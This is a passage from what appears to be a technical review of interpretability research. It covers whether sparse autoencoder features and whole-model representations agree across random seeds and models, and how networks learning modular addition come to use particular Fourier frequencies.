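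Unstable features tend to be rarer and more superficial. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tor", while stable features include one for reflexive pronouns and another for phrases such as "no longer". Unstable features also contribute less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for their being active less often, and removing the stable ones still harmed the predictions far more.

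A control experiment gives reason to trust the stable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable. Yet many of the features scored well on an automatic test of whether a written description predicts when a feature is active. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that a feature is real, including for the interpretable unmatched features that Paulo and Belrose found.

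Unstable features seldom recur individually, but they are not simply noise, because as a group they occupy a similar subspace in every SAE. The subspace that best fits the unstable features of one SAE also closely fits those of another. A classifier trained on one SAE to recognise unstable features from their directions worked about as well on the others.

A two-dimensional example shows how the subspace can recur when the features don't. Suppose SAE A has three features pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in a plane, while SAE B has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every feature is at least 60 degrees from any feature in the other SAE, so no cosine is above 0.5 and nothing matches. But both SAEs can rebuild any point in the plane from at most two of their features. For the point (1, 0), SAE A uses its feature at 0 degrees. SAE B adds its features at 60 and 300 degrees:

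(0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0)

The data and the loss determine whether training favours one of these dictionaries. If the activations cluster at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, an L1 penalty favours SAE A, because it reconstructs (1, 0) with a total activation of 1 and SAE B needs 2. Training a TopK SAE with k = 2 favours neither, because both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. If the activations are spread evenly around the circle, neither loss favours either dictionary, and the random seed determines which one the SAE learns.

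The subspace of unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues call low-rank is low-rank only relative to that of the stable features. By their measure, its effective size is roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the same number of stable features. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture about 59% of the variation among directions scattered evenly through the layer, so some of the overlap between SAEs would occur by chance. The evidence supports a shared region with partly arbitrary directions inside it, but not a set of small, separate planes.

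### Comparing features between models

To compare SAEs trained on different models, researchers run the same text through both models and pair features that are active on the same tokens. They can't compare the features' directions by cosine similarity, because each model has its own arbitrary axes and may have a different number of dimensions.

Lan and colleagues did this for several pairs of language models, mostly from the same family but of different sizes or generations. They discarded features that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and kept only pairs whose strongest activations shared a keyword. They then tested whether the paired features had similar geometric relations to one another in both models.

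For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, the similarity was 0.70 on a measure that allows linear maps between the two sets of features, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A stricter measure, based on the distances between features, gave 0.195, compared with close to zero for random pairings. Some groups of related features agreed better than others. For 24 features about emotions in two Pythia models, the first measure gave 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. For features about countries in two Gemma models, it gave 0.39, and the difference from shuffled pairs was not statistically significant.

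This is good evidence that some features have similar relations in different models. It is much weaker evidence about whole dictionaries, because Lan and colleagues typically kept only about 20% of the pairs. The discarded features may be specific to one model, or one of the SAEs may have missed them, and this method can't distinguish these two cases.

Training one dictionary for several models avoids the need to match separate dictionaries. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes SAEs with a single list of feature activations, from which a separate decoder for each model rebuilds that model's activations. This removes the disagreement between separately trained SAEs, but the method gives the models a common dictionary by design, so the existence of one is weak evidence of convergence. It is more informative to measure how much of each model's activations the common features can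 rebuild.

Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries trained separately on two embedding models, Google's Gemini model and Nvidia's Nemotron. Each dictionary had 131,072 features. About 11,000 pairs of features, or only about 8% of either dictionary, had activations correlated at 0.7 or higher, and about 27,000 reached 0.5. The matches include features for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch, which are too specific to arise just because both models process English text. The true overlap between the models is probably higher, because two large SAEs often miss each other's features even when trained on the same model, and the search covered only a limited number of candidates for each feature.

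### A fault of the tool, or features that are not discrete?

Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation between seeds to the SAE's loss, which has many local optima where training can stop. They conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge, apart from the order of their features, if the SAEs share one objective, have enough data and reach the best solution, and if there is only one best solution, a condition called identifiability. When dictionaries still disagree, at least one of these conditions has failed.

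Some of the instability certainly comes from the design of the SAE. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 10% of features were unstable in TopK SAEs, but only 0.3% were in standard ReLU SAEs with a similar number of active features. GPT-2's own features can't explain this difference, because both designs were trained on the same layer. The ReLU SAEs were less accurate, however, explaining 83% of the variance in the activations compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries were more stable than ordinary TopK SAEs and reconstructed the activations almost as well.

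More training doesn't remove the problem entirely, as the unstable share in the main GPT-2 experiment levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. One explanation is that some of what models represent is continuous and has no natural division into separate features. Lan and colleagues cite work that found features for the months arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. An SAE has to represent such a circle with separate directions, and more than one set may work equally well, as in the two-dimensional example.

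Peng and colleagues defend the view that features are discrete. Their theory assumes that a representation is a sum of a few "atomic" features, and it predicts that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. About 70% of the features in their 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary they trained. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. The theory could also explain why small dictionaries are more consistent across seeds, since they would contain mostly common features. Peng and colleagues argue that circles and similar shapes can arise from discrete features that tend to be active together. But they tested only text embeddings, so their findings may not hold for the internal layers of language models.

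Reproducible subspaces don't establish that the features within them are continuous. Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data from 100 known, discrete features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time but failed to identify the 20 individually, and the features they learned in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs. An unstable feature may therefore be part of a continuous structure, or the SAE may have failed to recover a discrete feature. SAEs cause the instability in at least some cases, and the evidence that features are not discrete is still only suggestive.

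*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that researchers report how stable SAE features are across seeds, along with reconstruction error. Comparisons between models need the same check, which means training several SAEs on each model. If two SAEs trained on a single copy of Pythia-160M share only 42% of their features, a similar overlap between SAEs trained on two copies with different seeds would not show that the copies had learned different things.

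## Do whole representations become more alike as models improve?

Matching neurons or SAE features means pairing parts of one network with parts of another, and the pairing often fails. Researchers can avoid this pairing by comparing the geometry of whole representations, such as which inputs each network places close together. Networks look much more similar when compared this way. On some measures the similarity also grows as models become more capable, but researchers dispute how much of the growth is real and whether it extends beyond each input's nearest neighbours.

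### Two similarity scores

One of the two main scores, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), comes from the 2019 paper by Kornblith and colleagues and ignores rotation and overall scale. Researchers run the same m inputs through a layer of each model, which gives two tables of activations, X and Y, with one row per input. They subtract each column's average and compute two new tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry K_ij is large if the first model's activations for inputs i and j differ from the average in the same way. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, with the sums running over all pairs of inputs:

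CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / (√(Σ K_ij²) · √(Σ L_ij²))

The score lies between 0 and 1. K and L have one row and one column per input, regardless of how many neurons a layer has, so the score can compare models of different widths.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information. For each input i, N_A(i) is the set of k inputs whose activations lie closest to it in model A, and N_B(i) is the same set for model B:

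overlap = average over all i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose two models each have a layer with a single neuron, and its activations for five words are:

| | cat | dog | horse | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Model B | 4 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 11 |

With k = 2, each animal's nearest neighbours are the other two animals in both models, which gives six matches. The nearest neighbours of "car" are "bus" and "horse" in model A and "bus" and "cat" in model B, which gives one match. "Bus" also has one match. The total is eight of ten possible matches, an overlap of 0.8. CKA, which for single neurons is the squared correlation, is 0.70.

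An overlap of 0.8 is less impressive than it looks, because chance alone would give an average of 0.5 here. If model B's activations were randomly shuffled across the inputs, each neighbour in model A would have a k/(m − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in model B. With 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs, that chance is 10/999, or about 1%, so a score of 0.1 is about ten times the chance level.

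The two scores can also disagree. A third model with activations of 0, 1, 3, 30 and 50 gives every word the same two neighbours as model A, so their overlap is 1, but their CKA is 0.94 because the distances between activations differ.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who know the world only from shadows on a cave wall. Under the hypothesis, photographs and captions are like two sets of shadows, and a capable enough model recovers the same underlying structure from either.

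Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with various designs, training objectives and datasets. They grouped the models by their performance on a benchmark of varied image tasks, then measured the neighbour overlap within each group on photographs of places. Representations were most similar within the most capable group.

The second experiment compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. It measured how well an image's neighbours in the vision model corresponded to its caption's neighbours in the language model. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it matched the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that matched the vision model DINOv2 more closely also did better on a test of common sense and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

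Huh and colleagues also cite evidence from model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. Lenc and Vedaldi found in 2015 that a classifier trained on photographs of objects still performed well when stitched to one trained on photographs of places, and that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Unlike the scores, stitching tests whether one network can use the other's representation.

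The representations of vision and language models match only partly. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair of layers in newer models on the same Wikipedia data. The best match between the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B was 0.143, while a pair of vision models reached 0.538 and a pair of language models about 0.5. On datasets with cleaner captions, some pairs of vision and language models exceeded 0.3, which is higher than the score of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

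### Why representations might converge

Huh and colleagues offer three explanations. One, the multitask explanation, is that every task and training example adds a constraint, and fewer representations can satisfy all the constraints as their number grows. A network that only has to separate animals from vehicles could rely on fur, legs or the background. If it must also name the species and judge the animal's size, some of those shortcuts stop working. Cao and Yamins had already proposed that harder tasks have fewer solutions, which they called the contravariance principle.

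In the capacity explanation, small networks may be unable to represent the best solution, so they learn different approximations to it, while large networks can reach it. But a large network can also represent many more functions that fit the data equally well, so capacity alone could just as easily increase variety. The third explanation addresses this problem, because deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data. If this tendency is stronger in larger networks, they should learn the same fit more often.

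None of these explanations implies that a representation is fully determined. If a network computes its outputs by multiplying its final representation by a weight matrix, that matrix can undo any invertible linear map applied to the representation. The original and transformed representations can therefore produce the same outputs, so no number of tasks can determine which one a network learns.

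Identifiability theorems give conditions under which this is the only freedom left. The argument is short for a language model in which the probability of each next word y after a text x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Here f(x) is the final representation of the text and g(y) is a list of weights for the word. Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′ of the same dimension n, gives exactly the same probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities of any word y and a fixed reference word y₀ is then also the same in both models. Taking logarithms gives:

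f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

If the differences g(y) − g(y₀) for n words are linearly independent, these n equations determine f(x) completely. f(x) then equals f′(x) multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every text. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of words provides more than enough equations for a few thousand dimensions.

This guarantee covers only the final representation and requires identical outputs, which two models never quite have in practice. It also allows the two representations to differ by any invertible linear map, so two models could satisfy the theorem exactly and still have a CKA below 1 and different nearest neighbours.

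*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a stronger theorem for networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of an input from another. If two kinds of data depict the same world, and the training pairs link the same states of that world, then training on each is the same problem in different coordinates. The solutions agree up to a rotation, which would make both scores equal 1. These conditions are hard to meet. A caption, for example, omits most of what is in an image, and the paper uses this to explain why language models only partly match vision models.

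Even a rotation-invariant similarity score isn't meaningful everywhere in a network. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that some transformations inside attention layers change the angles between activations without changing the model's outputs. Angles and distances measured there can therefore differ between two models that compute the same function.

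### Does the growth survive a correction for chance?

Even among unrelated representations, larger models can score higher. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons. One is width. The chance level of neighbour overlap depends only on k and the number of inputs, but that of CKA rises with the dimension of the representations. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average score after shuffling one model's inputs:

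chance CKA = √(d_A · d_B) / (m − 1)

Here d_A and d_B are the effective dimensions of the two representations, roughly the number of directions over which their activations spread. If both are 200 and there are 1,024 inputs, unrelated representations score about 0.20 on average. The other reason is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 24-layer models have 576 chances of a high score, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

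Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the inputs of one model many times and recalculating the highest score each time. The threshold is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. The calibrated score is 0 if the observed score is below the threshold, and otherwise:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability ranking. After calibration, the correlation was 0.45, and they saw no systematic increase in CKA with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

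The evidence from CKA was always weaker than the evidence from neighbour overlap. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that Huh and colleagues themselves found only a "very weak trend" with CKA. A correlation of 0.86 with a ranking is compatible with a weak trend, because a score that rises steadily can correlate strongly with the ranking even if it rises only slightly.

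Shi and colleagues argue that calibration can remove a real trend. They found that the threshold for the highest score follows the largest chance level among all layer pairs, which may come from layers other than the best-matching ones. Suppose a pair of small models has a highest score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, while a pair of larger models has 0.45 and 0.25. The calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.27, so the larger models appear less alike, although their best-matching layers scored higher before calibration.

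They tested this on four families of language models, each compared with 17 vision models. In the table, 1 means CKA always rises with the size of the language model, and −1 means it always falls.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibrating the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

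The trend remained only in Pythia, where CKA grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated scores at a layer chosen in advance, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its original direction in all four model families.

This weakens the case against global convergence but doesn't establish that convergence occurs. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which Shi and colleagues had not expected. Small choices in how the activations are processed can also reverse a trend. At the middle layer in BLOOMZ, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, but −1.00 and −0.92 with a simpler normalisation. Neighbour overlap is therefore robust to calibration but not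 to every change in procedure.

### What the shared structure consists of

Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap is local and measures which inputs are related but not how far apart they are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated these two properties by comparing minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the inputs, so it extends across the whole representation. More capable models shared more links, even after calibration. But the trend flattened when the lengths of the links also had to agree, and the same happened for nearest neighbours. You and colleagues argue that models converge on relations between inputs at every scale, but not on exact distances.

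The evidence for the global part of this claim is thin, because every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these local links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. In nearly all pairs, the models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but there was no clear sign that this number grew with model size.

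Bangachev and colleagues suggest why models would agree on neighbours but not distances. In their account, each object has a few attributes, and a model represents the object as a sum of directions, one for each attribute. Objects that share many attributes are neighbours in any good model, but the distances vary because each model weights the attributes differently, depending on its training. If one model gives colour twice the weight that another does, a red car and a blue car lie further apart in it, though the cars may still be closer to each other than to a horse. Consistent with this account, SAE features often agreed better between models than the activations they came from. Language models and text embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as expected if scarce data makes representations noisier.

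Neighbour overlap is harder to achieve on a larger test set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) expanded the Wikipedia comparison from 1,024 pairs of images and captions to a million. With the number of neighbours fixed, the link between a language model's capability and its match with vision models became much weaker. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop in overlap to a change of scale. The ten nearest of a million images are near-duplicates, while the ten nearest of a thousand may share only a general subject. In their test, with the number of neighbours fixed, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384, but rose from about 2 times the chance level to about 14 times. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the test set, the overlap stayed nearly constant. Vision and language models therefore agree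 much better on broad groupings than on fine ones, though they still agree to some extent on the fine ones.

The quality of the captions matters too. Herbst and colleagues measured the overlap between DINOv3 and each of 21 language models, then correlated it with the language models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so accuracy seems to matter more than length. Unlike in Huh and colleagues' original comparison, the overlap did not correlate significantly with performance on the math benchmark GSM8K. Any convergence may therefore be limited to knowledge that images and text both convey.

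Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similar geometry doesn't establish that networks share a model of reality. If two networks both have an activation pattern that occurs when the input involves dogs, the match doesn't show whether the pattern represents dogs, a typical dog outline or something else that tends to appear with dogs. They argue that answering this requires finding out how the rest of the network uses the pattern. The measurements support the weaker claim that networks develop similar and useful structures.

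### Untrained networks as a control

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that 14 language models from eight families were less alike after training than with random weights, the opposite of what we would expect if learning produced convergence. They ran 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness through each model and recorded its activations at the last token of the problem. The average CKA between models was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training, and neighbour overlap fell from 0.592 to 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that the transformer design makes models similar from the start and that training drives them apart.

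The control shows that a high score alone is not evidence of learning. Width can't explain the result, because the chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on a model's width. With the five neighbours that Usama and Chang used, that level is below 1%.

This doesn't mean that trained models have less in common in any important sense. A network with random weights still mixes the words it receives, so two problems that share many words will usually have similar activations in any untrained model. The problems also came from four benchmarks with different formats, which would make them easy to group without understanding them. Training could replace this crude similarity with a finer one that models only partly share, which would lower the score even if the models had learned many of the same things. This explanation is weaker for comparisons between images and captions, which have no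 raw input in common.

The size of the gap also depends on which layers are averaged. Elsewhere in the same paper, the CKA between models is 0.944 for middle layers, well above the untrained figure. None of these scores is calibrated against shuffled inputs. The comparison therefore needs repeating layer by layer, with calibration and with tests that separate shared wording from shared meaning.

Usama and Chang also report that models represent inputs similarly but reason differently. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, from the activations, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830), except in mathematics, where the pattern was reversed. Usama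 and Chang suggest that this is because mathematical problems permit fewer correct methods, which fits the contravariance principle, but they offered this explanation only after seeing the result.

The drop in later layers is plausible, because Herbst and colleagues also found that final layers never gave the best match. But it doesn't establish that the models reason differently. The measurements come from the last token of the question, before the model starts its answer, and late layers prepare a prediction in each model's own vocabulary. Models with different vocabularies could diverge there even if they solved the problem in the same way. The paper also gives a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the two averages cover quite different layers.

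In a further experiment, Usama and Chang tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a classifier to predict when one model would answer correctly. On another model, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the corresponding directions from the activations changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers. The classifier did only slightly better than guessing, so there may have been little shared information to remove.

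### Different designs and different seeds

Nearly all of these studies compare models that differ in design, training data and objective, and often in whether they process images or text. Agreement between such models is more striking than agreement between models that differ only in their random seed. But when they disagree, we learn little about the effect of the seed, because any of the other differences could have caused the disagreement.

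Training two networks with different objectives can be enough to make their representations differ. Shi and colleagues studied an idealised model of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give related inputs similar representations. They proved that, given enough data, two networks with the same contrastive objective agree on all distances between inputs, while two with different objectives agree only on the order of those distances. In simulations, 94 of 96 pairs with different objectives agreed on the order of distances among eight test inputs after about 17 billion training examples. The real vision and language models they examined didn't follow this pattern. Their distances differed in ways that no smooth stretching could explain, so the objective accounts for at most part of the difference between real models.

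Shi and colleagues also compared four pairs of Pythia-410M models that differed only in seed. They enlarged the test set from 256 to 16,384 inputs and kept the number of neighbours fixed, which makes the comparison finer. At the typical rates they measured, the neighbour overlap between a vision model and a language model falls by more than 90% over that range, and the overlap between two vision models falls by more than half. For the Pythia pairs it falls by about 4%, so they agree on close neighbours almost as well as on distant ones. This is compatible with the scarcity of matching neurons, because two models can have the same geometry along different axes.

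Networks that differ only in their random starting weights don't always learn the same geometry, though. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, from different random weights. Without regularisation, the initial weights determine how much the representation stretches in each direction, and training never corrects this. None of 48 such pairs met strict tests for matching neighbours, distances or CKA at any sample size, and neither did any of 500 pairs in the limit of unlimited data. Either adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, or starting from small weights made the pairs match reliably from about 4,000 training examples. With that much data, both networks in a pair also reliably represented the same subspace of the data under every training procedure, so the unregularised pairs differed only in how they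 stretched it.

The effect was weaker in image classifiers, which Shi and colleagues trained on 25,000 or 250,000 pictures. With weight decay and the larger dataset, all 96 pairs agreed on both neighbours and distances. Without weight decay, all 96 still agreed on neighbours, although Shi and colleagues had predicted they wouldn't reliably do so. The compared representations had only nine dimensions, which leaves far less room for variation than the thousands in a language model.

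## What does the seed decide in a network that learns modular addition?

When two networks' representations differ, researchers usually can't tell whether the networks also solve the task differently, because nobody knows how either one works. Modular addition is an exception. It is addition that wraps round at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. There are only p × p possible inputs, each with a known answer, and a network small enough to analyze completely can learn the task. Researchers can therefore say exactly what networks trained from different seeds have in common.

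In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113. Each network takes two numbers and scores each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on the rest. Each training step used the whole training set, so the order of the examples had no effect.

The networks memorised the training pairs within about 1,400 steps but kept getting other pairs wrong. In the main run, the network began to get nearly all of those other pairs right only after around 10,000 steps, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes grokking as the most complete demonstration that researchers can track a mechanism as it forms. After Nanda and colleagues understood the finished network, they looked for the same mechanism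 at earlier steps and found it growing gradually while performance on new pairs was still poor. Memorisation ended at about the same step in all five seeds, but the later stages came at different times.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

The network starts by looking up each number in its embedding, a table that holds a list of 128 weights for every number. Training arranges these weights so that the numbers lie on circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a lies at the point

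(cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a)), where w_k = 2πk/p

Moving from one number to the next therefore means moving k/p of the way round the circle.

When p = 7, the sum 3 + 6 equals 2. With k = 1, each step is about 51.4 degrees, so 3 lies at 154.3 degrees and 6 at 308.6. The two angles add up to 462.9 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9 degrees, the angle of 2.

The network has the coordinates of each point but not its angle, so it has to add the angles indirectly. Two identities from trigonometry do this, where A is the angle of the first number and B is the angle of the second:

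cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B

For 3 + 6, the first gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22 and the second gives (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is the position of 2.

The last step gives each possible answer c the score cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. This score is a weighted sum of the two coordinates just computed, with weights cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c), so an ordinary layer of weights can produce it. The scores for 3 + 6 are:

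| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum for k = 1 and 2 | Sum for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.5 |

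Any single frequency gives the correct answer the highest score, but some wrong answers score almost as high. Adding frequencies widens the gap, because each one gives high scores to different wrong answers. The extra frequencies matter more when p is large. With p = 113, frequency 14 gives the correct answer a score of 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 a score of 0.998. Frequency 35 gives that wrong answer −0.990, which rules it out, but both frequencies give more than 0.96 to an answer that is wrong by 16. Adding frequency 52 helps with that answer, because it gives it a negative score.

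Those three frequencies come from the main network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, which uses 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of cosines at these five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and about 85% of the 512 neurons respond mostly to a single frequency. The strongest evidence that the network relies on these frequencies is that removing any one of them from the output made performance much worse, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. The rest of the output was therefore noise, at least for this task.

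This evidence is strongest for the start and end of the calculation. Other researchers describe the middle step differently, as averaging two points on the circle (the Pizza description) or as sorting numbers into overlapping groups called cosets. They disagree about whether these are separate algorithms.

### Which frequencies, and how many

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks of the same design with other seeds. All four used the same method, but with different frequencies:

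| Network | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

There are 56 possible frequencies, since k and 113 − k describe the same circle. Three of them (31, 42 and 52) appear in two networks each, and none appears in more than two. If each network's frequencies were drawn at random, we would expect about 2.8 such repeats, so chance can explain the overlap. Five networks are too few to rule out a slight preference for some frequencies.

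There is also a mathematical reason to expect no preference among frequencies. In arithmetic modulo 7, doubling every number turns 3 + 6 = 2 into 6 + 5 = 4, which is also correct. A network that uses frequency 1 on the doubled numbers is using frequency 2 on the original ones. When p is prime, as 113 is, multiplying by a suitable number converts any frequency into any other. The task is therefore the same for every frequency, and only something random, such as the initial weights or the choice of training pairs, can favour one over another.

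The number of frequencies also varies by seed, but it depends on the network's design and training too. A network that Nanda and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs used only two. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, used between five and nine, perhaps because they needed backups. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* that the average number rises with p and with the width of the embedding. Most of their networks ended up with three to five circles. When the researchers kept only one circle, the network could no longer do the task. With two, the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero.

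### How the initial weights favour one frequency

Before training, a network's weights are a random mixture of all the frequencies. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how each neuron goes from this mixture to a single frequency. They studied a simpler network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and no shared embedding, and trained it to add modulo 23.

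After training, each neuron's input weights follow a cosine wave across the input numbers, and its output weights follow one across the possible answers. For a neuron with frequency k, the input weight for the number x is α·cos(w_k x + φ), and the output weight for the answer j is β·cos(w_k j + ψ). The amplitudes α and β set the size of each wave, and the phases φ and ψ set where it peaks.

The two phases have to fit together. The neuron adds the input weights for x and y, and the sum of the two waves is

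2α·cos(w_k(x − y)/2)·cos(w_k(x + y)/2 + φ)

In He and colleagues' theory, neurons square their input. Squaring a cosine doubles its angle, so the neuron's activation contains the wave cos(w_k(x + y) + 2φ). The output wave peaks at the correct answer, j = x + y, only if ψ = 2φ, so D = 2φ − ψ measures the mismatch between the neuron's input and output at that frequency.

Early in training, while all the weights are small, the waves grow at approximately these rates:

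growth of α = 2p·αβ·cos D

growth of β = p·α²·cos D

If one neuron contains two frequencies of equal size, with mismatches of 20 and 80 degrees, the first grows more than five times as fast, since cos 20° is 0.94 and cos 80° is 0.17. Its lead then widens, because larger waves grow faster and also correct their remaining mismatch faster. A frequency with a mismatch above 90 degrees shrinks at first, and by the time its phases line up, another frequency usually dominates the neuron.

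At this stage each frequency grows without affecting the others, so the process is more like a race than the competition He and colleagues describe. They call it a lottery ticket mechanism because each frequency's starting size and mismatch are random, and the frequency that starts with a large size and a small mismatch wins.

Their proof covers a narrower case than their experiments. It assumes neurons that square their input, training on all pairs in infinitely small steps, and frequencies that all start at the same size. Under these conditions, the frequency with the smallest mismatch almost always becomes dominant. The evidence that starting size also matters comes from the growth equations and simulations. They found nearly the same pattern in networks with the more common ReLU neurons, with a little activity also appearing at multiples of the main frequency.

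The account also doesn't explain why the transformers of Nanda and colleagues use only three to five of the 56 available frequencies. The wide networks of He and colleagues use all 11 of theirs, so the seed decides which neuron gets which frequency but not which frequencies the network has. In one test with 128 neurons constructed by hand, using more frequencies lowered the loss, from 1.64 with one to 0.03 with four and practically zero with all 11. One likely reason the transformers use so few is that all their neurons read from the same embedding, so no neuron can use a frequency that the embedding drops.

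### Predicting which frequencies remain

Ding and colleagues studied networks with a shared embedding, so their results bear more directly on which frequencies a whole network keeps. They measured each frequency's strength in the embedding before training, which they call its initial signal. An untrained embedding with at least p columns already contains a perfect circle for every frequency, in the sense that some weighted combination of the columns recovers it. Training strengthens a few of these circles and shrinks the rest towards zero.

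To test how much the initial embedding alone determines, Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks from each of ten random embeddings, varying the other initial weights and the training data. Frequencies with a stronger initial signal remained more often, and the correlation between a frequency's initial signal and the share of runs in which it remained was 0.85. But networks that started from the same embedding did not always keep the same frequencies.

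Ding and colleagues then changed the initial signal directly, which is better evidence of cause than a correlation. When they made one frequency much stronger than the others, it remained after training in nearly every run, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. In another test, they built embeddings with two strong frequencies and almost nothing else. The stronger one always remained. The other remained more often when its initial signal was stronger, but sometimes a frequency that had started close to zero grew during training and replaced it. They could not explain why this happened.

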